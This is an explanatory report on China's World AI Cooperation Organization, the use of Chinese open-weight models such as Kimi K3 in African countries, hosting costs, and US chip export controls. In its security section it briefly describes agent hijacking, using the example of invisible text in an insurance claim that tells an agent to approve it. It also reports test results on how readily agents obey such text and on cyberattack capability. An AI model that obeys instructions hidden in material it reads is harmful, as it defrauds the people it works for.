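Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in his WAIC keynote on 26 July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese Foreign Ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In June 2026 the Chinese government said it was speeding up preparations, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

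Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the treaty establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. No country had formally announced that it would join before then, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organization is intergovernmental because its members are states, although Lim and Lim called it "non-governmental".

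Eight more countries signed two weeks later, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. China counts these eight as founding members too, so they may have signed at the end of the month to meet a deadline for that status. Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while the other six signed through their embassies in China.

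A signature usually shows only that a government intends to join, and ratification binds it. The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, in a one-sentence decision that Beijing Daily (2026) published in full. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said China was the first country to ratify and WAICO now had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). He also spoke of the "preparatory process" and of getting WAICO to operate as a real entity, so it was evidently not yet operating as one.

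Russia followed on 18 November, when Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement. The decree requires the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to the state news site Vesti (2026). This suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined, a job that treaties often give to the host country.

### What does the agreement cover?

The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). WAICO's general aim is one almost any government could agree to: promoting international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

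RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of communications authorities in former Soviet countries, is more specific. It lists three objectives:

- wider international cooperation on AI
- more access to AI technologies and services
- safe, ethical and trustworthy AI

It also lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. The Russian trade news site Sostav (2026) gave nearly the same objectives four months later, so both probably drew on the agreement or an official summary of it. Neither list mentions a fund or shared computing facilities, though "access" could cover both.

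The Foreign Ministry's announcements of the agreement's signing and ratification do not describe WAICO's organs, voting rules or funding, or the conditions for the agreement to enter into force. These will affect poorer members more than WAICO's aims will.

The voting rules determine whether those members can outvote China, the host. In the UN General Assembly, each country has one vote. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded in Beijing a decade ago, votes depend mostly on how much capital each country has put in. China has about 26% of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. A consensus rule would let every member, including China, block decisions.

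Funding raises a similar problem. Equal fees would be trivial for China and a burden for Dominica, which has about 70,000 people. If China paid for nearly everything, membership would be cheap for the others, but they would have little influence over how WAICO spent the money.

Treaties of this kind usually take effect once a set number of countries have ratified them. WAICO could exist legally within months if it needs five ratifications, for example, but it might take years if it needs 20, because many parliaments are slow and some governments never ratify agreements they sign.

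### Who has joined?

China named only some of the founding members when it announced the signing. The table combines China's announcements with press reports, including AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), Starr's *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (2026) and TV BRICS's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation* (2026). The table leaves out nine of the 38 members, seven of them African.

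| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| East and Southeast Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar | Brunei, Vietnam |
| Central and South Asia | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | |
| Middle East | Oman | Iran |
| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia, South Africa | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
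| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica |

The 38 members are about a fifth of the UN's 193. The 29 in the table together have roughly 3 billion people, well over a third of humanity, but nearly half of those people live in China.

No G7 or European Union country has joined WAICO. India, the most important absentee from the Global South, was not among the founders. China is the only known member among the countries that stood out in Stanford's count of notable AI models, so WAICO can't do much to govern frontier models made outside China.

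American sanctions cut Russia, Iran and Cuba off from a lot of Western technology, so these members gave up few alternatives by joining a Chinese-led organisation. Their membership is weak evidence that the offer is attractive to countries with a choice.

Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, South Africa and Vietnam are better evidence, because they deal with both China and the West. Brazil and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative hosted by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so they evidently don't think they have to choose between China and the West.

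Brazil also has commercial reasons to stay close to Beijing. The two governments have been discussing cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026). On the day Brazil signed, the United States announced another tariff on Brazilian goods, as a Brazilian reporter pointed out at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's briefing the next day. Brazil must have decided to join before that, but the tariff shows why it might want other partners. Brazil has its own tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which shows that it isn't simply following China.

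Governments have been vague about what they expect from joining. Ethiopia's technology ministry said membership reflected the country's "growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). In Xinhua's account, the ministry named no service, funding or training programme it hoped to receive. This is consistent with the government seeing membership as cheap and possibly useful later.

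Many others came to Shanghai but did not sign. Representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations attended a high-level meeting on AI governance there on 18 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, but only 29 countries had signed two days earlier. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference, but Thailand was not among the five Southeast Asian countries that signed that week.

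### The case for WAICO, and the doubts

UN Secretary-General Guterres attended the signing and said at the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

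Guterres's presence gave WAICO some legitimacy, but his argument for including everyone supports the UN's own work on AI at least as well as it supports a separate organisation with 38 members. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), summarising the Chinese business magazine Caixin, described WAICO as a push to shape technology governance outside the UN system.

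President Tokayev of Kazakhstan was more enthusiastic about the organisation itself. He praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Kazakhstan is a founding member and has a deputy prime minister for AI, who signed the agreement. But Tokayev was speaking in front of his host, and Chinese state media chose which of his remarks to report.

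In a headline, Xinhua calls WAICO the world's "first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization". This is fair if it means a separate organisation with its own treaty, but governments were already cooperating on AI in other ways, including through the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020.

In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China described WAICO as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as that partnership. She thinks Xi is betting that developing countries can't afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made in institutions they didn't build. She thought this offer was more attractive than most, although China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology had not been very successful.

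Schaefer's main worry, that WAICO will steer poorer countries towards Chinese technology, is plausible because technical standards can favour the companies whose engineers write them. Suppose Chinese engineers write most of a WAICO standard for hospital AI systems. Chinese products would probably meet the standard from the start, while a French or Indian company would have to adapt its products. If Tanzania's health ministry then required the standard in its contracts, Chinese suppliers would have an advantage even if nobody had told the ministry to favour them. Once hospitals had stored their records and trained their staff on one system, switching would be expensive.

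But a standard can also make a country less dependent. If it lets products from different companies work together, a hospital can replace a Chinese model with a Brazilian one and keep the rest of its system. The effect depends on who writes the standards and whether outsiders can see and use them, which is another reason the voting rules matter.

Schaefer was also waiting for a broader range of countries to sign. Nine more have joined since the first signing, including Vietnam and Georgia, which adds some variety. China has named eight of the nine, and none of those is a leading AI power, so the broader range she was waiting for is still mostly missing.

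George Chen of The Asia Group expressed a similar view to Lim and Lim, saying Beijing was using the Shanghai conference for what officials call "AI diplomacy", to rally partners while China and the United States compete over whose models other countries adopt. An Asian diplomat quoted by Reuters was more reserved, saying China had been making inroads in Southeast Asia with capacity building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries".

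China's reply is that WAICO is open to everyone and supports the UN. On 18 July Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, invited all countries to join. When a reporter asked the day before how WAICO would relate to the UN's own platform for AI governance, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China was committed to governing AI under the UN framework and pointed to the UN resolution on capacity building that China had sponsored, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

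Lin did not explain how the two would divide the work. Openness also does not remove the worry about dependence, since a country can join freely and still end up tied to one supplier. In the same reply, Lin said China wanted closer alignment of countries' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, which could make Schaefer's worry come true.

### Compute, training and standards

WAICO could do most to narrow the AI divide by sharing computing power. Suppose ten countries each need 1,000 AI chips for one month a year to adapt an open model to their languages. If each country buys its own, they need 10,000 chips, which sit idle for the other eleven months. If they take turns, 1,000 chips are enough, with two months to spare. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, sharing would cut the cost from $300 million to $30 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

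The members would have to agree on who would use the machines first and where to put them, and they would have to find the chips. China is the only known member with a frontier AI industry, so it would probably supply most of the chips, and the result would look more like Chinese aid than a shared pool. China's own action plan already offers affordable computing services. WAICO could improve on that offer by letting users help set prices and decide who gets access, but nobody has announced such a scheme.

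Training people would be cheaper than supplying chips. If all 38 members paid $1 million a year, WAICO would have $38 million a year, enough for 1,900 people to take a master's degree at $20,000 each. The same money would buy fewer than 1,300 chips, about a thirtieth of the number India's national programme has deployed. The money could also fund jobs for graduates who go home, which short courses in China don't provide. So far the only training on offer is the 5,000 places that Xi pledged on China's behalf, and he did not say that WAICO would run them.

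Setting standards takes the least money and best fits WAICO's listed functions. Governments that now copy foreign templates for their AI rules could write a simpler template together, or agree on a common position before going to the international standards bodies. However, standards don't help a clinic that has no electricity, and companies that already have products to sell may gain the most from them.

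WAICO's priorities may have shifted since the proposal. In 2025 Ma said it would start with guidelines, but in November 2026 Guo said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Capacity building is closer to what Tokayev and Hun Manet asked for in Shanghai, but it costs far more than guidelines, and China has not announced a budget for it.

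## How much do open Chinese models help poorer countries?

WAICO has yet to provide anyone with computing power, but Chinese companies already publish AI models that anyone can download. Programmers in Uganda and Kenya have used them to build services they could not have afforded to build from scratch. But the models mainly benefit those who already have engineers and some hardware, and the most capable ones are too big for most institutions in poor countries to run themselves.

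### What a download contains

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets during training. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps these numbers on its own servers and sells access to the model, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them.

Anyone with an open model's file and suitable hardware can run it locally. Court and patient records can then stay in the country, and no foreign company or government can switch the model off. Users of closed models can suddenly lose access, as happened in June 2026 when the US government withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

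Users can also change an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new text. Mbugua Njihia, a Kenyan technology specialist, said in Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) that fairly small data sets are enough to adapt a model to a local language or industry. In Uganda, the former Google researcher Ernest Mwebaze adapted Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to build Sunflower, which gives farmers weather reports and crop advice in more than 30 Ugandan languages. He also tested American models but found Qwen better at these languages, cheaper and easier to customise, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026).

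A downloaded model does not come with chips, steady electricity or engineers. It usually doesn't come with its training data either, so someone who wants it to speak Luganda well still has to collect text in Luganda. It also doesn't update itself. An office that downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 got the most capable Chinese model at the time, according to the *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* by NIST, the US government's standards institute. A year later the office would still have the same model, while its developer, Moonshot AI, had moved on to much stronger ones.

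### Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, and published the weights on 27 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek V4, from another Chinese company, has 1.6 trillion, according to Fortune (2026).

The licence is generous to small users. Anyone may use K3 for internal research or build it into a product, according to Moonshot's announcement, carried by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 as *Kimi K3开放日*. The main exception is for companies that sell access to models. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in a year. A Kenyan start-up would be unaffected, but a large African telephone company, one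 of the likelier hosts, would probably have to negotiate if it wanted to host K3 for a whole country and charge for it.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* conceded that K3 "still trails" the two strongest closed models of July, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gap was small on most tests. The scores below come from *Kimi K3*, the documentation Moonshot published with the weights. GLM-5.2 is an open model that another Chinese company, Zhipu, had released a month earlier.

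| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 82.7 |
| Software engineering (DeepSWE) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Professional work (GDPval-AA v2, a rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1510 |

Moonshot took some of these scores from public leaderboards and produced others itself, using its own coding software for K3 on the first two tests. A bigger problem for a reader in Kampala is that none of the dozens of tests Moonshot reported is devoted to African languages, so the results don't show how well K3 handles Luganda.

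The comparison is also out of date. Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It comes close to Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5 in coding and beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Open models much smaller than K3 have also improved. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one with 375 billion parameters. On most coding and agent tests, it came first or second among the open models compared, but it was weaker at advanced science.

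### The hardware arithmetic

To run a model at a useful speed, all its weights normally have to fit in the memory of the chips. The amount of memory is easy to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The division by eight is there because a byte is eight bits. Developers often store each parameter in only 4 bits, which loses some precision but saves a lot of space. For a model with a trillion parameters:

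1 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 500 billion bytes, or 500 GB

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so at least seven are needed to hold the model's 500 GB of weights (500 ÷ 80 = 6.25). Serving users takes additional memory.

For K3, the formula gives:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 GB

1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5, so 18 chips

The real file is larger, at about 1,561 GB, because Moonshot kept some parts of the model at higher precision, as SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* explains. That raises the minimum to 20 chips. For each token, K3 uses only about 104 billion parameters, including 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised groups of parameters. This greatly reduces the computation needed, but not the memory, because the next token may need different experts.

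In practice 20 chips are not enough, because the chips usually come in servers of eight and users' conversations also take up memory. The smallest documented set-up with H100s has 32 of them, according to the cloud company Spheron. Newer chips have more memory, and a single server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can barely hold K3, according to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a popular free program for running models.

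The same formula shows how much easier smaller models are to host:

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | 80 GB chips for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 14 billion | 7 GB | 1 |
| K2-Horizon's 375B model | 375 billion | 188 GB | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3, actual file | 2.8 trillion | 1,561 GB | 20 |

The small model doesn't need a data-centre chip at all, because 7 GB fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer.

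### Buy, rent or pay by the question?

An eight-chip B300 server costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026). A buyer in Nairobi would also pay for shipping, import taxes, cooling and maintenance staff.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. Such a server draws about 14 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, or roughly 123,000 kilowatt-hours a year if it runs all the time. If the supply is steady, that costs about $18,000 a year at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

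Renting avoids the upfront cost. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* lists rents of $2.26 to $3.00 per chip per hour. At the highest price, a full year costs:

8 chips × $3 × 8,760 hours = $210,240

One server is also the minimum. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running K3 as a service, and renting 64 chips at the same rate would cost about $1.7 million a year.

The cheapest way for most users to try K3 is to let someone else run it. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. Suppose a health worker's question takes 1,000 tokens and K3 produces 3,000 tokens, including the reasoning it always does before answering. The question then costs $0.003 + $0.045, or just under five cents. A year of use would cost:

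| Questions a day | Paying by the token | Renting one server |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $8,760 | $210,240 |
| 12,000 | $210,240 | $210,240 |
| 50,000 | $876,000 | $210,240, if it can keep up |

For a district hospital with 500 questions a day, renting its own server would cost 24 times as much as paying per token. A national health service might save money with a server if it kept the server busy. Few African institutions are therefore likely to host K3 on their own.

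But a hospital that pays Moonshot by the token gets few of the distinctive benefits of open weights. Its questions go to a foreign company's computers, as they would with Claude. It does gain some bargaining power, because other firms can host the same model. Willison counted seven companies offering K3 on the day the weights came out, though most charged the same as Moonshot.

Projects with a narrow purpose can get more from a small or medium-sized model. In Kenya, Sentai Simons and Daniele Pisani used a Chinese model to build JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into searchable databases. They adapted the model with about a million legal files and spent around $25,000 on development and maintenance, according to Xinhua. The finished system takes up about 140 GB, according to China's *Science and Technology Daily*, so it would fit in the memory of two H100s.

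Simons said that doing the same with Claude would have cost more than $1 million. That looks high for reading the files once, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed 10,000 tokens per file and $10 per million tokens. He may have been counting longer files or years of customers' searches. Even if Claude had cost only $100,000, the Chinese model would have been much cheaper.

### Who uses Chinese models?

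Chinese models are clearly popular with developers, but it is much less clear how many of those developers live in poor countries. The available counts measure different things.

*The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models were the basis for 70% of new adapted versions in February 2026, up from 10% in November 2023, while the European Union's share fell from a peak of 58% to 4%. Adaptations are a better sign of capacity than downloads, because one server can download the same file repeatedly. Neither count shows which countries the users are in.

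OpenRouter sells developers access to about 400 models through one account. The New York Times found that Chinese models made up about half of all use there in August 2026, up from less than a quarter a year earlier. *The ATOM Report* gives a share of over 70%, but apparently only of the use of open models. Both figures cover only OpenRouter's customers, who may prefer cheap models more than most people do.

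*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined research papers from 2023 to June 2026 that used only one family of AI models. Use of open models rose in every group of authors but was highest among those at Chinese institutions, and the growth was concentrated in Qwen. Some of the worldwide success of Chinese open models may therefore come from Chinese researchers using domestic models.

*Chatbot users.* Microsoft's estimates are the only ones here broken down by country. In January 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba, 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria. In Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, its share was 11% to 14%, according to Republic World (2026).

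The very high shares outside China are in countries where American services face restrictions, so we can infer little about Brazil or Mexico from Cuba's 49%. DeepSeek was also often the default chatbot on phones from Huawei and other Chinese companies, according to ClickOrlando (2026), and many users may have just opened the app that came with their phone.

Microsoft's estimates for Africa are uncertain too, because the company infers phone use from desktop activity, as its *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) explains. Bright Simons of the Ghanaian think tank IMANI said there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to tell whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa, according to *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west*.

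Microsoft's figures also don't measure whether open weights are building capacity. Someone who uses DeepSeek's chatbot sends questions to DeepSeek's servers, much as a ChatGPT user sends them to OpenAI's. A Ugandan farmer who uses Sunflower relies on an open Qwen model that Ugandans have adapted, but probably isn't counted as a Qwen user.

Case reports give a better idea of what people build. Besides Sunflower and JibuDocs, one example is Curacel, a Nigerian company that uses Zhipu's GLM models alongside Western ones to process insurance claims and detect fraud. It found that the Chinese models did about as well on high-volume work and cost less. The *Science and Technology Daily* reports that other Nigerian developers are making study tools for secondary schools, that Ghanaians are making local chatbots, and that thousands of African developers have taken up Chinese models in the past year.

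These reports call for some caution, because much of the coverage comes from Chinese state media and the same two or three projects appear again and again. But Beijing didn't invent them. The New York Times interviewed developers in Kenya and Uganda, and *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report carried by allAfrica, also describes Sunflower. One of the most enthusiastic sources, Michael Michie, told Xinhua that most of his clients choose Chinese models because Kenya has few AI chips. His company specialises in local chip infrastructure, so he gains when customers run models locally, but he also knows the shortage at first hand.

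### Does this create dependence on China?

Kendra Schaefer, who warned of such dependence, thought the lack of cheap, open American alternatives increased China's opportunity. How right she is depends on how people use the models.

People who use a Chinese company's app or pay it by the token depend on it most, because the company can raise the price or end the service. Mwebaze's team depends much less on Alibaba, which can't take back a file that others have already downloaded. If a better model appeared elsewhere, the team could fine-tune it on the same Ugandan text. That would take time and money, but the team wouldn't have to start again.

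Some dependence would remain even then. Few institutions in poor countries can train a competitive model from scratch, so they need somebody else to publish the next one. Chinese companies also offer African developers free computing credits and engineering help, according to Chinese state radio's summary of the New York Times report. This help is useful, but people tend to stay with tools they have learned. In Kenya, Huawei built a data centre at Konza, outside Nairobi, with a Chinese loan, and the M-Pesa payment service runs on Huawei technology. A government that added Chinese models to such ties would find it harder to quarrel with Beijing.

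John Tanui, the senior Kenyan civil servant responsible for digital policy, said African countries hoped to benefit from both American and Chinese technology. To some extent they already have to use both, because the easiest ways to run K3 use American chips. Njaaga reports in *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* that Kenyan researchers want African governments to build their own systems on Chinese open models instead of importing finished technology. That would be closer to capacity building than a chatbot app, but it requires engineers and computing power that these countries lack.

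A wider choice of open models would reduce the risk. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model with 250 billion parameters that roughly matches DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Korean office work. Its developers suggest using the same method for other languages that existing models serve poorly. South Korea's example is hard to copy, however, because the developers trained the model on 10 trillion tokens, far more text than exists in digital form in Luganda or Amharic.

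### Censorship and security

Chinese law requires public AI services to avoid content that the government considers subversive, and developers often train the models themselves to avoid it. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI found that the DeepSeek models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

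CAISI is part of the government of China's main rival, so its findings are worth confirming elsewhere, but anyone can test for the bias by asking a DeepSeek model about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The bias matters little for advice on coffee plants, but much more in a history lesson or when a journalist asks about Chinese loans to their own government.

Open weights offer a partial remedy, because users can retrain the model. The American company Perplexity did this in 2025 and published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that answers questions the original avoided. But a school in Niger is unlikely to have anyone who could retrain a model or notice a subtler bias.

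Weak security can harm a model's users or other people. Users are at risk from hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. For example, a fraudster could add invisible text to an insurance claim, telling the agent to approve it. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on DeepSeek's models were far more likely to obey such instructions than agents built on American ones. More recent Chinese models may be better, as NIST reports that GLM-5.2 seems to resist hijacking more than the other Chinese open models CAISI has tested.

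Other people are at risk if criminals use the model to break into computers. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3's ability to do this in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

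People who run an open model themselves can remove even strong safeguards. Poorer countries may suffer more from this than rich ones, since many of their governments and companies have old software and few security specialists. Moonshot argues that open models also let more organisations check and repair such software. That is true in principle, but an attacker needs only one weakness that hasn't been fixed.

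### Will companies keep giving models away?

Schaefer sees two reasons why Chinese developers might stop releasing open models. Each generation costs more to train, which makes it tempting to keep the best models closed and charge for them. More capable models are also more dangerous to release.

Moonshot has already moved a little in both directions. Its licence for Kimi K2 only required very large commercial users to display the model's name, but the K3 licence requires large companies that sell access to models to make a deal with Moonshot, presumably so that it can share in their revenue. Before releasing K3.1 Pro, the company removed hacking-related material from the training data, saying it did not want to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). Beijing may also limit what companies can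 share abroad.

But none of this has stopped the releases so far. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro roughly when it had promised, less than four months after K3. Neither change does much harm to a Ugandan or Kenyan developer. Giving models away also brings Moonshot attention and customers, because most people who want to use a model this large will pay someone to run it.

If Alibaba stopped publishing models tomorrow, Sunflower would keep working. The farmers who use it would lose out only gradually, as closed models got better at Ugandan languages and Mwebaze had no new version of Qwen to build on.

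## Who restricts access to advanced AI, and with what effect?

Chinese companies might also stop publishing their models because Beijing tells them to. On 7 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Ten days later, Xi objected in Shanghai to "overstretching the concept of national security" in AI. His complaint fits both the limits Chinese officials were discussing and the actions of the United States, which controls exports of advanced chips and in June briefly cut foreigners off from two of the most capable models.

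So far, the restrictions have mostly affected China and a handful of countries with large data centres. Few institutions in the poorest countries could afford the restricted chips or models. Of the planned restrictions, a Chinese one could hurt those countries most, because it covers the kind of open models that programmers in Uganda and Kenya build on.

### American controls on chips

The United States has been tightening its controls on AI chips since October 2022. The aim is to deny Chinese companies the computing power for military and civilian frontier models, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Sales of the most advanced chips to China are still illegal.

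But a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a Malaysian data centre. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, tried to close this loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to:

- any data centre in the world, if the exporter knows it will provide large amounts of computing to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo
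- Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the recipient or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States
- countries on older American control lists, including the embargoed ones

The Bureau defines "large amounts" by a measure called total processing performance. For each chip, this is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

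1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The limit is 12 million for a data centre together with any others linked to it:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

This limit constrains companies that train large models or serve huge numbers of users. Running Kimi K3 as a service on 64 H100s would use about a twelfth of it.

The embargo list has long included some of the world's poorest countries, such as Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The chip rules apply directly to these countries, although needing a licence is a much smaller obstacle than the price of the chips.

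Most poor countries, including Kenya, Uganda and Ghana, are on none of the lists. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Bureau issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, would have extended chip licensing to the whole world, including these countries, with different terms for different tiers. It also covered the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights.

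### The five countries

The new rule's stated reason for requiring licences for the five countries is a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might end up with buyers the United States has not approved. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive a week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

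Washington therefore had some reason to worry about Southeast Asia, but its reason for including Brazil is less clear. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) says that the rule doesn't give a reason, and that the most likely explanation is a data centre being built at the port of Pecém for TikTok, the video app founded by China's ByteDance.

The rule requires a licence rather than imposing a ban, and it is less than three weeks old, so the evidence on its effects is mostly forecasts. An industry source told The Nation Thailand (*US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19*, 2026) that Thai data centres would face higher costs and possible delays. They would have to find out who owns each customer, who actually uses the chips and whether the customer rents them out to others. Data centres that depend on Chinese customers would have the most trouble,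 while cloud services that don't use advanced chips should continue normally.

According to the same source, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would probably gain business in Thailand, because their data centres can qualify for the exemption for American companies. The exemption has a security rationale, since Washington can supervise American firms more easily than Thai ones. But it may also make it easier for a Thai company to rent chips from Amazon than to buy its own. The Bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), mentions protecting national security and promoting the worldwide use of American technology.

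Nobody seems to have published shipment figures for the five countries since the rule took effect. Thailand's government, which is reviewing the rule, cited a chip import share of 0.7%, according to a headline in The Nation Thailand. If that figure covers only chips shipped from the United States, it is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips and the American rules apply to those too.

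Much stricter controls apply to China, where an eight-chip B300 server sells for about $1 million, nearly twice the American price. This suggests that the controls have made such servers much more expensive but have not kept all of them out.

The rules may tighten. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators want officials to track chips after they are sold. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect but did not resolve their disputes over chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

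### The order on Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable was for the general public and Mythos for cybersecurity specialists. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

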